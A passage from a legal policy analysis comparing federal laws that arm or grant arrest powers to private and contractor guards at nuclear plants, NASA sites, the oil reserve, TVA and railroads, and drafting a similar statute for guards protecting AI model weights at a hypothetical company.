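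The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that state law on force still applies. In its *NRC Response to Public Comments*, the agency noted that its rules already require companies to train armed guards on state law about deadly force. It was responding to Robert Andrews, a former congressman, who wanted a further rule on when licensees' guards may shoot. Andrews pointed out that Department of Energy guards may use deadly force to protect weapons-grade material, while the authority of licensees' guards to do so was "ambiguous". The NRC replied that the subject was outside the scope of the rule.

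The NRC's rule for power plants, 10 CFR 73.55, requires companies to train guards to use enough force to counter the force directed at them. That includes deadly force when guards reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or when other applicable law allows it. The rule does not separately permit guards to shoot to protect nuclear material. Guards with machine guns must follow the same NRC rules on force as other guards.

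Suppose an unarmed worker runs out of a private fuel plant with highly enriched uranium, which could be used in a bomb. Unlike a DOE guard at Pantex, the plant's guard has no federal permission to shoot and must rely on state law.

Some Michigan legislators evidently thought state law needed to be clearer. MichiganVotes' *2014 SB 757* (2014) describes a bill to let nuclear plant guards use deadly force to stop people breaking in to hurt someone, sabotage the plant or steal nuclear material. A committee recommended passing it. The bill would have had little purpose if section 161A already protected guards who shot for those reasons.

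### The arrest power that Congress left out

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) originally wanted to protect its licensees' guards from state prosecution. In November 2001, it told the chairman of a House committee that its proposal for these guards had been before Congress for at least 12 years (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2001). The Senate had passed the proposal twice in the previous Congress, but the full House had never voted on it.

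Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, told a Senate hearing in June 2002 that some states let guards use their weapons only against an immediate threat to someone's life. He thought guards would act more dependably if they worried less about prosecution. According to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Plant Security* (2003), Congress had already extended the protections of DOE guards to those at uranium enrichment plants run by the United States Enrichment Corporation. That company was private by then, but it leased the plants from the government, so the precedent is closer to a government-owned site like Pantex than to a privately owned plant like Diablo Canyon.

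The NRC proposed adding licensee guards to section 161k, which would have let them carry guns and make arrests under federal law. To address the section's problem with private property, the draft would have let guards enforce laws "applicable to" designated private facilities and privately held property important to national defense, as well as laws about United States property. An AI statute could use the same approach, though "applicable to" is loose and might cover any federal crime committed at the site.

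After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC also asked for better weapons for plant guards, because some state laws kept them from having the kinds that DOE guards carried. Senators Inhofe and Smith then introduced S. 1586, which would have let licensee guards carry guns and make arrests. ProPublica's *S.1586* lists no major action on the bill after the June 2002 hearing. Senators Reid, Clinton, Lieberman and Jeffords backed S. 1746, which in its original form would have replaced the private guards with a federal force.

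Meserve opposed the federal force, and some of the objections would apply equally to AI sites. The NRC would have needed more than 5,000 new employees, nearly twice its existing staff. It would have written the security plans, carried them out and judged its own work. During an attack, the guards would have answered to the NRC while the plant's operators answered to the company. Meserve also argued that private guards were already well trained and that heavy spending on nuclear plants might leave less for chemical plants and other dangerous sites.

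Senator Corzine of New Jersey, who had not decided whether to support a federal force, found this unpersuasive. He said the need to protect chemical plants too was hardly a reason to protect nuclear plants less, and that a federal force might bring more consistent standards. Meserve called the first point fair. The NRC's worry about judging its own work is harder to answer, but it applies only if the guards work for the NRC rather than another department.

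In July 2002 the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works combined the two bills and kept the private guards. As the committee explains in *Nuclear Security Act of 2002* (2002), each site would instead have had a federal security coordinator. Licensee guards could have made arrests only after the NRC approved an application for that power. The committee also said the bill allowed regulations to shield guards from state prosecution, although the bill's provisions on weapons and arrest did not mention prosecution. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the whole bill would cost $486 million over five years, before fees from the industry.

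The bill reached the Senate's calendar on November 12, 2002, shortly before that Congress ended, and LegiList shows no later action. Another bill failed in the next Congress, and in 2005 the committee tried again with S. 864. Its section 161A was very close to the one now in force and included no power of arrest.

The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Security Act of 2005* (2005) does not give a reason for dropping the power of arrest. According to the report, the NRC had already used its existing powers to order more guards, stronger training and tighter access, and the bill was meant to fill the remaining gaps. Arrest may have seemed less urgent than firepower, since a plant's guards mainly have to hold off attackers until the police arrive. This is a guess, and no recorded vote shows that Congress considered the power of arrest and rejected it.

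Congress enacted section 161A in August 2005 as part of the Energy Policy Act, granting the NRC's newer request, for weapons. The same act met two of the NRC's older requests by widening the federal crime of sabotage at nuclear plants and letting the NRC ban unauthorized weapons there. The NRC had also wanted guards to have arrest power and express protection from state prosecution, but Congress granted neither, so guards gained no federal power to arrest anyone for those crimes.

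### Seventeen years to a rule

Section 161A could not take effect until the NRC issued guidelines with the Attorney General's approval, which took more than four years, until September 11, 2009. The NRC had proposed gun rules in October 2006 as part of a larger revision of power plant security, but it had to leave them out of the final version in March 2009 because the guidelines were still not ready (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2023).

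The first guidelines would also have required every plant in an eligible class to run the new background checks, including plants that had no interest in special weapons. The NRC concluded that this would add cost without improving security, and issued revised guidelines in 2014, again with the Attorney General's approval.

Some plants wanted permission sooner, and ten licensees at eight sites applied after the NRC published a new proposed rule in 2011. In June 2013 the NRC issued an order making them eligible. Two licensees at one site withdrew, and the NRC approved the other eight by individual orders in September 2015 and January 2016, a decade after Congress acted.

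Six of the seven approved sites were in states with strict gun laws. Four were in New York (Indian Point, FitzPatrick, Nine Mile Point and Ginna) and two in California (Diablo Canyon and San Onofre). The seventh belonged to BWXT Nuclear Operations Group, which handles highly enriched uranium in Virginia.

The final rule appeared in March 2023, more than 17 years after the statute. It met little opposition, since the NRC counted only 18 sets of comments over the whole period and most supported the change. But the NRC probably slowed the rule by combining the gun provisions with new duties to report security incidents and suspicious activity, and with a further part on cyberattacks that it had to split off.

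An AI statute could avoid part of this delay by taking effect on a fixed date. The 2015 and 2016 orders show that once a statute is in force, an agency can approve individual sites before it has a general rule.

### Two permissions, few users

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws* makes four classes eligible: power reactors, facilities with the most dangerous quantities of weapons-usable material, storage sites for spent fuel, and shipments of spent fuel. A company in one of these classes may choose to apply for either of two permissions.

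The first permission is firearms preemption alone, which lets guards have items such as semi-automatic rifles and large magazines even where the state bans them. To apply, the company names the site, explains why it wants the permission and describes how it will run background checks. The checks begin once the NRC accepts the application for review. The company must later confirm under oath that enough guards have passed to fill its minimum number of posts.

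Companies also have to show a need. According to the draft guide, they typically do this by showing that state or local law bans a weapon that the plant's approved security plan requires.

The second permission adds enhanced weapons, which are machine guns, short-barreled rifles and short-barreled shotguns. The company must specify the number, type and caliber of the weapons and submit revised plans for security, training and emergencies. It must also assess what could happen if a guard fired one by accident or on purpose, including the danger to people outside the site and near the training range. The assessment may leave out the possibility that a properly screened guard attacks colleagues with the weapon.

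After approval, the company must register each enhanced weapon in its own name, even if a contractor employs the guards. It counts the weapons every month and checks every serial number once a year. If it cannot resolve a discrepancy within 24 hours, it must report the weapon as lost or stolen. The weapons may leave the site only for training, for repair or to escort a shipment, and a company employee must go with any contractor guards who take them.

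All eight early approvals were for preemption alone. Public figures suggest that use has remained low since the rule took effect. PolicyRisk's *NRC Checks Firearms Backgrounds for Nuclear Guards* (2025), a summary of a government notice, gives the NRC's estimate of 550 background checks a year from six respondents, while the country has more than 50 nuclear power plant sites. Most of these sites are probably in states that already allow the guns their guards carry.

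As of July 2026, the NRC had kept this system, with both permissions still in its rule. It had last amended the rule on background checks in June 2024. The agency was revising many of its other reactor rules, and PolicyRisk lists a proposal on licensing and oversight that was open for comment until November 9, 2026. The rules on the use of force are in separate sections from the two permissions, so the NRC could change either without the other.

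### A draft clause for AI sites

The draft below follows the structure of section 161A. "The Secretary" means whichever official Congress puts in charge, and a covered site is one that official has designated.

1. **Permission.** The Secretary may authorize guards at a covered site, including a contractor's employees, to possess, carry, transport and use specified firearms, ammunition and magazines for their official duties.
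2. **Override.** Guards may act under the authorization despite any state or local law that bans or limits those items. The company may buy them, and a licensed dealer may supply them, despite the same laws and 18 U.S.C. 922(b)(2).
3. **Findings.** The Secretary must first find in writing that the site's security plan requires the items, that state or local law would prevent their use, and that the company has dealt with the danger to other people in and near the building.
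4. **People.** Everyone with access to the weapons must pass a fingerprint check by the Attorney General at least every five years. Federal and state laws that bar particular categories of people from having guns continue to apply.
5. **State licenses.** Guards must hold any license or permit that the state requires. The state may not refuse one because of a weapon that the Secretary has authorized. In an emergency that the Secretary declares, a guard with an armed guard's license from another state may work at the site for up to 30 days.
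6. **Excluded weapons.** The Secretary may not authorize machine guns, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns or explosives.
7. **Force and arrest.** This section does not change the law on when a guard may use force or make an arrest.
8. **Start and end.** This section takes effect 180 days after enactment. The Secretary's guidelines take effect unless the Attorney General objects within 90 days of receiving them. When an authorization ends, the company has 30 days to remove or surrender any item that state law forbids.

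If Ostrander asked to give its guards in Santa Clara semi-automatic rifles with 30-round magazines, it would first have to show that its security plan requires them. No agency licenses AI companies as the NRC licenses reactors, so the Secretary would have to review the plan from scratch. Ostrander could argue that its guards must hold off an armed team until the police arrive. But the Secretary might reasonably refuse, because guards in California can already carry ordinary handguns and shotguns, and no known attack on a data center was an armed attempt to steal weights.

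A nuclear plant usually has open ground and fences around it, and the NRC requires a weapons safety assessment only for enhanced weapons. But Ostrander shares its Santa Clara building, and a rifle bullet could pass through a wall into another tenant's office. The third paragraph therefore requires Ostrander to address this risk even for ordinary rifles, perhaps by using different ammunition or locking up the rifles except during an attack. The designation would also need to state whether the site includes the shared lobby and loading dock.

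If the Secretary approved the rifles, Ostrander could ship some from West Texas or buy new ones. The second paragraph protects the dealer as well as the company. Section 161A overrides the federal ban on sales that break state law, but it expressly authorizes only guards, so a cautious California dealer might not want to rely on implied permission to sell.

Each guard would still need California's registration and firearms permit. The state would keep its own screening but could not use the permit to block the rifle. Ostrander could also bring in its Texas guards during a declared emergency, which it cannot do now. Those guards would have to pass a check against both states' categories of banned people.

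The seventh paragraph matters most if the engineer runs for the parking lot with the drive. An authorized rifle would give a guard no more right to shoot than a pistol would, and California law would still forbid shooting unless the engineer threatened someone's life or safety.

If Ostrander later moved its weights out of the building, the Secretary would end the authorization and California's ban would apply again. The company would have 30 days to send the rifles to Texas or hand them in. Without that period, it could be committing a crime as soon as the authorization ended.

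## Armed guards at NASA sites and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve

Two laws from the autumn of 1988 counter a possible objection to a statute for AI guards, that Congress gives private guards federal powers only where someone might steal materials for a bomb. In October, Congress let contractor guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, carry guns and make arrests. In November, it let guards at NASA, the space agency, make arrests; they could already carry guns.

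Guards do not get firearm and arrest authority just by working at a federal site. The Federal Protective Service secures ordinary government offices, largely with contractors. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024), the service was working with the White House budget office on legislation to give those guards limited firearm and arrest authority. Congress has tended to legislate for one kind of site at a time, so a separate law for AI sites would not be unusual.

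### NASA's guards

Section 20133 of title 51 of the U.S. Code dates from 1958. It lets NASA's Administrator arm employees of contractors and subcontractors when the Administrator considers it necessary "in the public interest". This is a looser test than the "common defense and security" of section 161k. The guards must be protecting U.S.-owned property at a facility that the United States owns or has under contract.

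For thirty years, NASA's guards had no federal power to arrest anyone. In 1988, Section 20134 gave that power to the guards whom NASA has authorized to carry guns, under regulations that the Attorney General must approve. They may arrest a person without a warrant for any federal offense committed in their presence, or for a federal felony if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it.

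This power is much broader than that of DOE's nuclear guards, who may make arrests only for certain federal crimes. NASA's guards can also make arrests for computer intrusion, theft of trade secrets or an assault at the gate, as long as the act is a federal crime.

The statute lets guards make arrests only while they are protecting property that the United States owns, leases or controls, and that NASA or one of its contractors administers. The property must be at a facility that NASA owns or has under contract.

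The section on arrests covers leased property, but the section on guns covers only property that the United States owns. Only guards with permission to carry a gun can make arrests, so the broader wording on arrests helps only guards who also protect something that the United States owns. In section 161k, by contrast, the wording on guns is broader than the wording on arrests. A drafter should describe the property once and use that description for both powers.

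### NASA's rule on force

NASA's regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Security Programs; Arrest Authority and Use of Force by NASA Security Force Personnel* (1992), requires guards to complete an accredited course and receive written certification before they may arrest anyone. They must requalify with their guns every six months.

NASA guards may use deadly force only when they reasonably believe that a person poses an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury to someone, so they may not use it to protect property alone. They also may not use it solely to stop a fleeing suspect, or fire solely to disable a moving vehicle.

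NASA has irreplaceable property, such as the one-of-a-kind spaceflight hardware and samples from other worlds mentioned in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Security Management Practices* (2019). If an unarmed thief ran off with one of those samples, a guard could chase and tackle the thief but not shoot. A company that wanted its guards to shoot to protect model weights would need a better argument than that the weights are valuable or hard to replace.

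NASA seems to have introduced a mistake when it amended the rule in 2013. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) had let guards arrest someone for "any offense against the United States" committed in their presence, which follows the statute. The current text refers to an offense against the government, NASA "or a NASA contractor". Stealing a contractor's toolbox might be a crime only under state law, and section 20134 gives guards no power to arrest anyone for a state crime. The amendment also removed the instruction to give a Miranda warning after an arrest. NASA (2013) described its changes as nonsubstantive and issued them as a direct final rule, a procedure agencies use for changes they expect nobody to oppose.

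### A power that some centers do not use

NASA had about 1,605 protective staff when its inspector general examined them in 2019, and all but 128 worked for contractors. NASA's training academy taught all of them to make arrests, but the head of each NASA center decided whether they could do so there.

At one center, guards had to hand in their arrest certificates when they returned from the academy. Its leaders said the center had too few incidents to justify the power and relied on the local police. This is some evidence against the need for arrest powers at AI sites, at least where the police can arrive quickly. But the NASA Office of Inspector General also found that the differences between centers, along with a mix of federal and state jurisdiction, had caused confusion and hesitation among guards and local police. It recommended a consistent policy on arrests, and NASA agreed.

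The inspector general also found that one center used armed, uniformed guards to drive an airport shuttle for employees outside business hours, although the guards had no authority to carry guns off NASA property. Managers said this saved money but could not produce a formal analysis of the savings. A private company would also be tempted to give its guards other jobs. An AI statute should therefore let guards carry guns only to protect the covered site, not for whatever duties the employer assigns.

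### The oil reserve and its trespass law

The Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores oil in underground salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. DOE runs it with the help of contractors. *Public Law 100-531* (1988) contains two short sections on the reserve's security, one about guards and the other about trespass. Both remain in force.

The section on guards, 42 U.S.C. 7270a, covers employees of DOE and of its contractors and subcontractors at any tier. They may carry guns if the Secretary of Energy has designated them and they have qualified under guidelines that the Attorney General has accepted. The section names the reserve and its "storage or related facilities" without mentioning who owns the property, and it lets the guards protect people there as well as oil.

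Guards may arrest a person for any federal offense committed in their presence. For a felony that a guard did not see, the guard needs reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it, and the suspect must still be in the immediate area or fleeing from it. This location limit applies to DOE's own employees as well as contractors, unlike the similar limit in section 161k.

The next section, 42 U.S.C. 7270b, gives the guards a federal trespass offense to enforce. It lets the Secretary regulate entry to the reserve and ban dangerous weapons and explosives there. Anyone who willfully breaks the regulations commits a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison.

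DOE's regulation *Trespassing on Strategic Petroleum Reserve Facilities and Other Property* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) prohibits unauthorized entry and requires notices at every entrance and at intervals along the perimeter. A guard can arrest a protester who reads the notice and then climbs the fence in front of the guard. A lost hiker who missed the signs has probably committed no federal crime, because the hiker did not enter willfully.

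A NASA rule similarly prohibits unauthorized entry to its property, and the U.S. Code's *Violation of regulations of National Aeronautics and Space Administration* makes willfully breaking NASA's security regulations a crime, also punishable by up to one year in prison. That law also covers property in a contractor's custody under a NASA contract, even if the United States does not own it. NASA could therefore make trespass a federal crime at some private sites where section 20133 would not let it arm the guards.

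### Deadly force at the reserve

DOE published its rules for the guards, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (10 CFR Part 1049), in November 1991, three years after the statute. Guards may use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it necessary to protect themselves, or other people at the reserve, from an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. They may not use it to protect oil, pumps or pipelines alone. A guard could shoot a saboteur who was trying to set fire to a building with workers inside, but could not shoot one who was wrecking an unattended pump and endangering no one.

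Part 1049 copies much of DOE's earlier rules for its nuclear guards, who may shoot to prevent the theft of plutonium. The copied details include the arrest procedure and the ban on warning shots, so the department probably left out the provisions on property deliberately. The oil mattered enough for Congress to arm the guards, but DOE evidently did not think that losing some of it justified killing someone. An agency writing rules for AI guards would have to decide whether stolen weights are more like the oil or the plutonium.

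The federal rule on deadly force is narrower than Texas law, which sometimes allows such force to stop a theft at night. Part 1049 ends with a disclaimer that it does not limit "otherwise lawful activities", so a guard who shot an oil thief at night might still have a defense under Texas law, even though DOE had not authorized the shooting. If Congress wants one standard for AI guards in every state, it should make the federal limits on force binding and omit this kind of disclaimer.

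The training rules would be easier to copy. The guards' basic course covers legal authority, tactics, unarmed defense, first aid, elementary firefighting, and how to work without damaging the site. Twice a year, guards must show they can shoot accurately by day and night with the type of gun and ammunition they use on duty. A guard who fails twice must take remedial training, and one who then fails twice more loses the authority to carry a gun and make arrests. DOE suspends the same authority after any incident in which a guard uses a gun, until it has investigated.

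### The Tennessee Valley Authority's police

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that supplies power to about 10 million people in seven states. Its officers are much closer to ordinary police than the guards at NASA or the reserve are. Under 16 U.S.C. 831c-3, enacted in 1994, the TVA's board may designate employees as law enforcement agents. These agents have the same basic power of arrest as NASA's guards. They may also carry out warrants, and may investigate crimes if no other federal agency with jurisdiction is doing so or if that agency agrees.

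The agents' authority covers land and facilities that the TVA owns or leases, and adjoining areas that the board defines and describes in the Federal Register. The agents may act outside these areas to catch someone fleeing, to protect the TVA's property or staff, or to help other police forces. An AI statute could use the provision on adjoining areas to cover a substation or access road just outside a campus, which an attacker might find easier to target than the main building.

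The statute also preserves state and local governments' civil and criminal jurisdiction over TVA land, and it requires the Attorney General to approve the guidelines under which agents use their powers. It contains no rule on deadly force, so the details depend on those guidelines. It also does not expressly override state gun laws.

None of these powers extends to contractors. The TVA also has contract guards, whom its police department manages under a separate program. The department itself had 126 employees in June 2022, 58 of them in its law enforcement branch, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Organizational Effectiveness* (2023).

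The inspector general interviewed 122 of the employees. Only ten raised concerns about jurisdiction or inconsistent enforcement, and only twelve thought the department emphasized law enforcement over physical security. Managers said they were trying to balance the two. Still, police work could distract guards from watching doors and checking badges, which is most of what an AI company needs them to do.

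Even agents with full police powers need suitable rules to enforce. TVA had had a federal police force for more than twenty years when its *Protection of Archaeological Resources* (2016) proposed changing its regulations so that its agents could issue citations for minor violations of the laws protecting archaeological sites.

### Leasing part of the Texas campus

Suppose NASA rents one building, Hall 3, on Ostrander's campus in West Texas. NASA fills the hall with its own servers and hires Ostrander to run and guard them. The security firm that supplies Ostrander's guards becomes a NASA subcontractor.

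Under section 20133, NASA could now authorize the guards at Hall 3 to carry guns, because they would be protecting federal property at a facility under contract. Once trained and certified, they could also make arrests there. But if NASA rented the servers along with the hall, the United States might own nothing inside, in which case the guards would not qualify for either power. This could be a serious obstacle, since customers often rent computing power instead of buying the machines.

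A contract to train a model raises the same question about the weights. In each case in the table, the guards are assumed to work for a NASA contractor or subcontractor, and the United States is assumed to own nothing else at the site.

| Arrangement with Ostrander | Guns under section 20133 | Arrests under section 20134 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA uses Ostrander's model over the internet | No | No |
| NASA rents a hall and the servers in it | No | No, although leased property would otherwise be enough |
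| NASA controls who may copy the weights, but Ostrander owns them and the drives | No | No, although controlled property would otherwise be enough |
| NASA owns the drives that hold the weights | Yes, to protect the drives | Yes, while protecting the drives |
| NASA rents a hall and installs its own servers | Yes, at the hall | Yes, at the hall |

The guards' powers would have a firmer legal basis if NASA owned the drives that store the weights than if it owned only the weights, because a court might doubt that Congress meant "property" to include a pattern of numbers when it used the word in 1958.

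The lease would not cover the rest of the campus. If Ostrander kept its own weights in Hall 1, guards who protected only that building would gain no new powers, even if the weights were identical to NASA's. A guard at the main gate could argue that the gate protects Hall 3 too. To avoid a dispute, the lease or the guard contract should expressly include the gate and the road to Hall 3.

This would work oddly if the engineer with the drive took Ostrander's weights from Hall 1 and ran past Hall 3. The guard at Hall 3 could make an arrest if he or she had reasonable grounds to believe that this was a federal theft of trade secrets, although NASA had lost nothing. The guard at Hall 1, who saw the engineer take the drive, would have to rely on Texas law. Section 20134 also does not provide for pursuit, so the guard at Hall 3 would probably lose the federal power of arrest once the engineer reached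 the public highway.

A lease alone would also not give the federal government general lawmaking power over Hall 3. The state would normally have to give up or share its own power over the land, and the United States would have to accept. NASA applies its traffic rules to leased property only where federal jurisdiction is exclusive or shared with the state. Without either kind of jurisdiction, local police would normally handle a drunk driver outside Hall 3.

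A lease in Santa Clara would also leave a problem with state gun laws. Neither NASA section expressly overrides them, so guards carrying rifles that California bans would have to rely on the same kind of implied permission as DOE's nuclear guards.

The wording Congress used for the oil reserve would avoid most of these difficulties. If a statute named Ostrander's campus or provided a way to designate it, the guards' powers would not depend on who owned each server. But DOE already ran the reserve, so Congress did not have to consider how that wording would work at a private company's site. For such a site, Congress might want conditions in return, such as federal inspections or a say in who may enter.

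Ostrander could instead rent land from NASA, as some other companies do. The United States would still own the land, so NASA could authorize contractor guards to protect it even if the weights and servers were privately owned. The guards could then arrest someone for stealing the weights, as long as they were also guarding the federal property. Ostrander and NASA would have to agree on who would pay for the guards. In 2019 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had no standard way to calculate the cost of protecting its tenants, and that its security offices were not always involved in planning for them.

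## Railroad police and armored-car crews

Federal law lets guards make arrests at some sites where the government has a stake in what they protect, but section 161A lets the guards of private nuclear plants carry guns without giving them arrest power. Railroad police come closer to what Ostrander might want. They work for private companies, protect private property and make arrests, and a federal statute lets them do so in more than one state.

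Railroad police still get their power to arrest from a state. The federal statute only extends that power to other states, and another federal statute does much the same for armored-car crews' permits to carry guns. Congress may find this easier to accept than overriding state law, since the states keep control of licensing. But neither statute helps guards until a state has issued them a commission or permit.

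### How a commission crosses a state line

American railroads first hired private detectives such as Allan Pinkerton, and later gave some of their own employees guns and badges. Pennsylvania began to regulate these employees in 1865, after complaints of abuse, according to *Authority of the Railroad Police* (2009), a Police Chief Magazine column by a lawyer for Amtrak's police. Most states now have a similar law. For more than a century, an officer's powers usually ended at the border of the state that granted them, so an officer who followed cargo thieves from Illinois into Indiana had to stop and ask a colleague there to take over.

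Congress removed this limit first for Amtrak and then, in 1990, for railroads generally. The law is now 49 U.S.C. § 28101, and a short regulation, 49 CFR Part 207, sets out the procedure.

The railroad must first ask the state where its candidate lives or mainly works to commission that person as a police officer. In New York, for example, the superintendent of state police makes the appointment on the railroad's application, under the New York State Senate's *When railroads may designate police officers*.

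The railroad then writes by certified mail to every other state where the officer will work. Part 207, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 49*, lists what the letter must contain, including color photographs of the badges. The officer's authority in the other state begins when the letter arrives, and Part 207 gives that state no procedure for objecting to a particular officer. The letter must give the date of the officer's training in the laws of the state that issued the commission, but apparently need not mention any training in the laws the officer will enforce in the other state.

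A railroad police officer working in another state enforces that state's law. If an officer commissioned in Illinois catches a thief in an Indiana rail yard, Indiana law determines whether the act is a crime and whether the officer may make an arrest. Section 28101 creates no crimes, and it covers only the protection of the railroad's people, property and cargo, and of defense shipments.

Under Part 207, a railroad police officer has police powers only on railroad property, except that the officer may pursue a suspect who leaves the property and may use those powers elsewhere if state law permits. *Freight Railroad Police* (2025), a fact sheet from the Association of American Railroads, says the officers have full powers "both on and off railroad property", which is true only in some states. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court read its state's law narrowly in *Commonwealth v. Firman* (2002). It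 held that being on duty and seeing an offense was not enough for transit police to act off the property, because the encounter needed a closer connection to the transit system's interests.

The statute and the regulation also differ on what powers a visiting officer has, which an AI bill would have to settle. Section 28101 gives the officer the authority of a "police officer" commissioned in the state, while Part 207 gives the authority of a "railroad police officer" commissioned there. In a state with no railroad police, a visiting officer would seem to have ordinary police powers under the statute's wording but none under the regulation's. Minnesota had no railroad police until 2024. Johnson (2024), in *Bill Summary H.F. 1718*, a nonpartisan analysis for the Minnesota House, took the narrower view that a state must authorize railroad police before they have jurisdiction there. On that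 view, a state can deny jurisdiction to all visiting officers by not authorizing railroad police.

Congress has since made the law more flexible. In 2007 it let one railroad lend officers to another. In 2015 it let railroads use contractors as police, and gave an officer who moves to a new state a year to apply for a commission there. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Police Officers* (2016) put the 2015 changes into Part 207 without public comment, because the agency considered that it was only copying the statute. Part 207 now defines railroad police to include contractors, but still provides only for a railroad to "designate employees". The statute probably fills this gap. A bill for AI guards should avoid the same gap, because most of those guards work for security firms.

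### Training and numbers

No federal standard governs the training of railroad police. They attend state-approved police academies, take further courses during their careers and often need the same certification as other police, according to Police Chief Magazine. A state may accept training from another state's academy or a federal center, but it can still require instruction in its own law.

There are few railroad police. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2026) cites the railroad association's figure of 525 "annual commissions". The agency multiplied this by a 10 percent turnover rate to estimate how many notices railroads send to states each year. That calculation makes sense only if 525 is roughly the number of serving officers, though the phrase could mean something else. In 2016 the agency estimated that its rule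 would affect about 30 railroads, because most small ones cannot afford police.

Railroad police cover large areas. Union Pacific's *Safeguarding Your Shipments* describes a network of 32,000 miles in 23 states. In Wyoming, Union Pacific and its competitor BNSF each had one trained security officer for 900 miles of track, according to the Casper Star-Tribune (2013). An AI company instead needs guards at the same few doors day and night.

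Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. If Ostrander had ten posts at each of its two sites and wanted a police officer at every one, it would need about 100 officers, or almost a fifth of the railroads' national total. Keeping one commissioned officer on duty at each site would take about ten. The other guards could watch doors and search bags, and call the officer when somebody refused to stop.

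### Police who answer to a company

Critics of railroad police object that officers will tend to serve a company that can fire them. The Sierra Club's *Self Policing Rail Companies One More Hazard* (2022) cites Tavengwa Runyowa, a lawyer for the families of three dead Canadian railroad workers. Runyowa argues that railroad police can claim jurisdiction over deaths for which the railroad may be liable, and that the railroad can fire the investigators at will. Runyowa's cases are Canadian, but American railroad police also work for railroads.

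Other complaints concern oversight. Newser's *Railroad Police Exist, and There Are Issues*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, mentions accusations of harassment, racial profiling and assault. It also quotes Lloyd Larsen, a Republican legislator from Wyoming, who said that no one outside the companies "knows what they do." The ACLU of Southern California alleged in a lawsuit that Union Pacific's police were stopping and holding people for the federal immigration agency. If so, a private force was doing a public task that has little to do with guarding trains.

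These accounts don't establish how common abuse is, and Newser notes that railroad police usually work without complaints. But Part 207 does little to address the criticism that oversight is weak, since it contains no rule on the use of force, no complaint procedure and no provision for federal inspections.

The worst precedent dates from 1866, when Pennsylvania extended its railroad police law to coal and iron companies. A drafter who copied section 28101 for AI companies would be taking the same step. The companies chose and paid the officers of the Coal and Iron Police, and the state commissioned them with very little supervision. The force became notorious for violence against striking workers. In 1929 some of its officers beat a miner to death, and two years later Governor Gifford Pinchot revoked the force's commissions.

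Supporters reply that the alternative is often no police at all. All Aboard Minnesota (2024), a group that promotes passenger trains, asked the governor to sign Minnesota's bill after reporting crime at the main station in St. Paul. The railroad also pays for the officers, so taxpayers don't have to.

In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), a private guard who was also a deputy sheriff had arrested Black visitors for refusing to leave a segregated amusement park. The Supreme Court treated the guard's acts as the state's and reversed the convictions. A company officer who uses police powers therefore has to respect constitutional limits that do not bind an ordinary guard. This protects the public, but the limits on police searches could also apply to Ostrander's bag checks at the exit. Ostrander would do better to leave the checks to guards without police commissions.

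Minnesota has gone furthest in meeting the objection by statute. The Minnesota Legislature's *Railroad Peace Officers* requires a railroad to appoint a state-licensed peace officer as chief. The railroad may not use its officers to enforce company rules unrelated to crime, or to investigate any matter involving a lawsuit by or against the company. It must give its unions a copy of its policy on these limits, and it is liable for what the officers do on the job. If the state's police licensing board suspends or revokes the chief's license, the whole force disbands.

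Railroads still hire their officers, pay them and decide what they work on. SMART-TD (2024), a rail workers' union, was therefore too hopeful when it welcomed the law as a way for officers to investigate accidents "without the influence of railroad managers". The ban on investigating lawsuits may also come too late in some cases, since a family might not sue until months after a worker's death.

The conflict of interest could be sharper at an AI company. Suppose Ostrander's engineer is running for the parking lot to give a federal investigator the drive, which holds test results that the company has hidden. Federal law protects people who report a suspected crime by disclosing trade secrets to an official in confidence. Ostrander's officer cannot easily check the engineer's story and has an obvious reason not to believe it. An AI statute could limit the harm by requiring the officer to hand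 the engineer and the drive to outside police at once, and by barring anyone at Ostrander from examining the drive or questioning the engineer further.

The statute should also restrict access to police databases. Railroad police in many states can search state criminal records. When Wyoming debated a railroad police bill in 2003, Wayne Reese, a legislator and locomotive engineer, asked why an industry should have information meant for law enforcement, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union. An AI company would have even more use for such data than a railroad. Officers could get what they need for an arrest by calling the local police dispatcher.

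### Gun permits for armored-car crews

A crew that drives cash from Texas to California passes through New Mexico and Arizona. Congress concluded in 1993 that crews could make such trips legally and safely only if each state honored the others' weapon permits. It also found that the industry was carrying more than $1 billion in currency and food benefits every day and that robbers often attacked the crews.

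The resulting law, the Armored Car Industry Reciprocity Act, takes up only two pages of Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. Crew members must have a weapon license from the state where they mainly work and meet that state's other requirements for the job. They may then work on an armored car in every state, carrying any weapon the license covers, without a letter to the other states. The Act overrides inconsistent state and local laws.

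This works only if the state that issued the license met certain minimum standards:

- Before issuing a first license, it must establish that the crew member had classroom and range training that year with each weapon the license covers.
- It must check the person's criminal record that year and find that federal law does not bar him or her from having the weapon.
- At renewal, it must establish that training has continued and that the person is still eligible.
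- The license may last no more than two years, or up to five in states that had already provided for longer terms by law before October 1996.

The original act required new proof of training and a new record check every year, and it covered only carrying the weapon. In 1998 Congress dropped both requirements for renewals and added the right to "function as" a crew member, presumably because a state could honor the gun permit and still demand its own guard's license.

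The act does not name anyone to decide whether a state's licensing meets the standards. If Texas's training rules fell below them, a Texas crew member might learn in an Arizona court that the license had never been valid there. An AI statute could avoid this by having a federal official publish a list of qualifying states.

The act gives crews no power of arrest and has no rule on when they may shoot. The law of the state where the truck is still governs both.

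### Driving the weights to California

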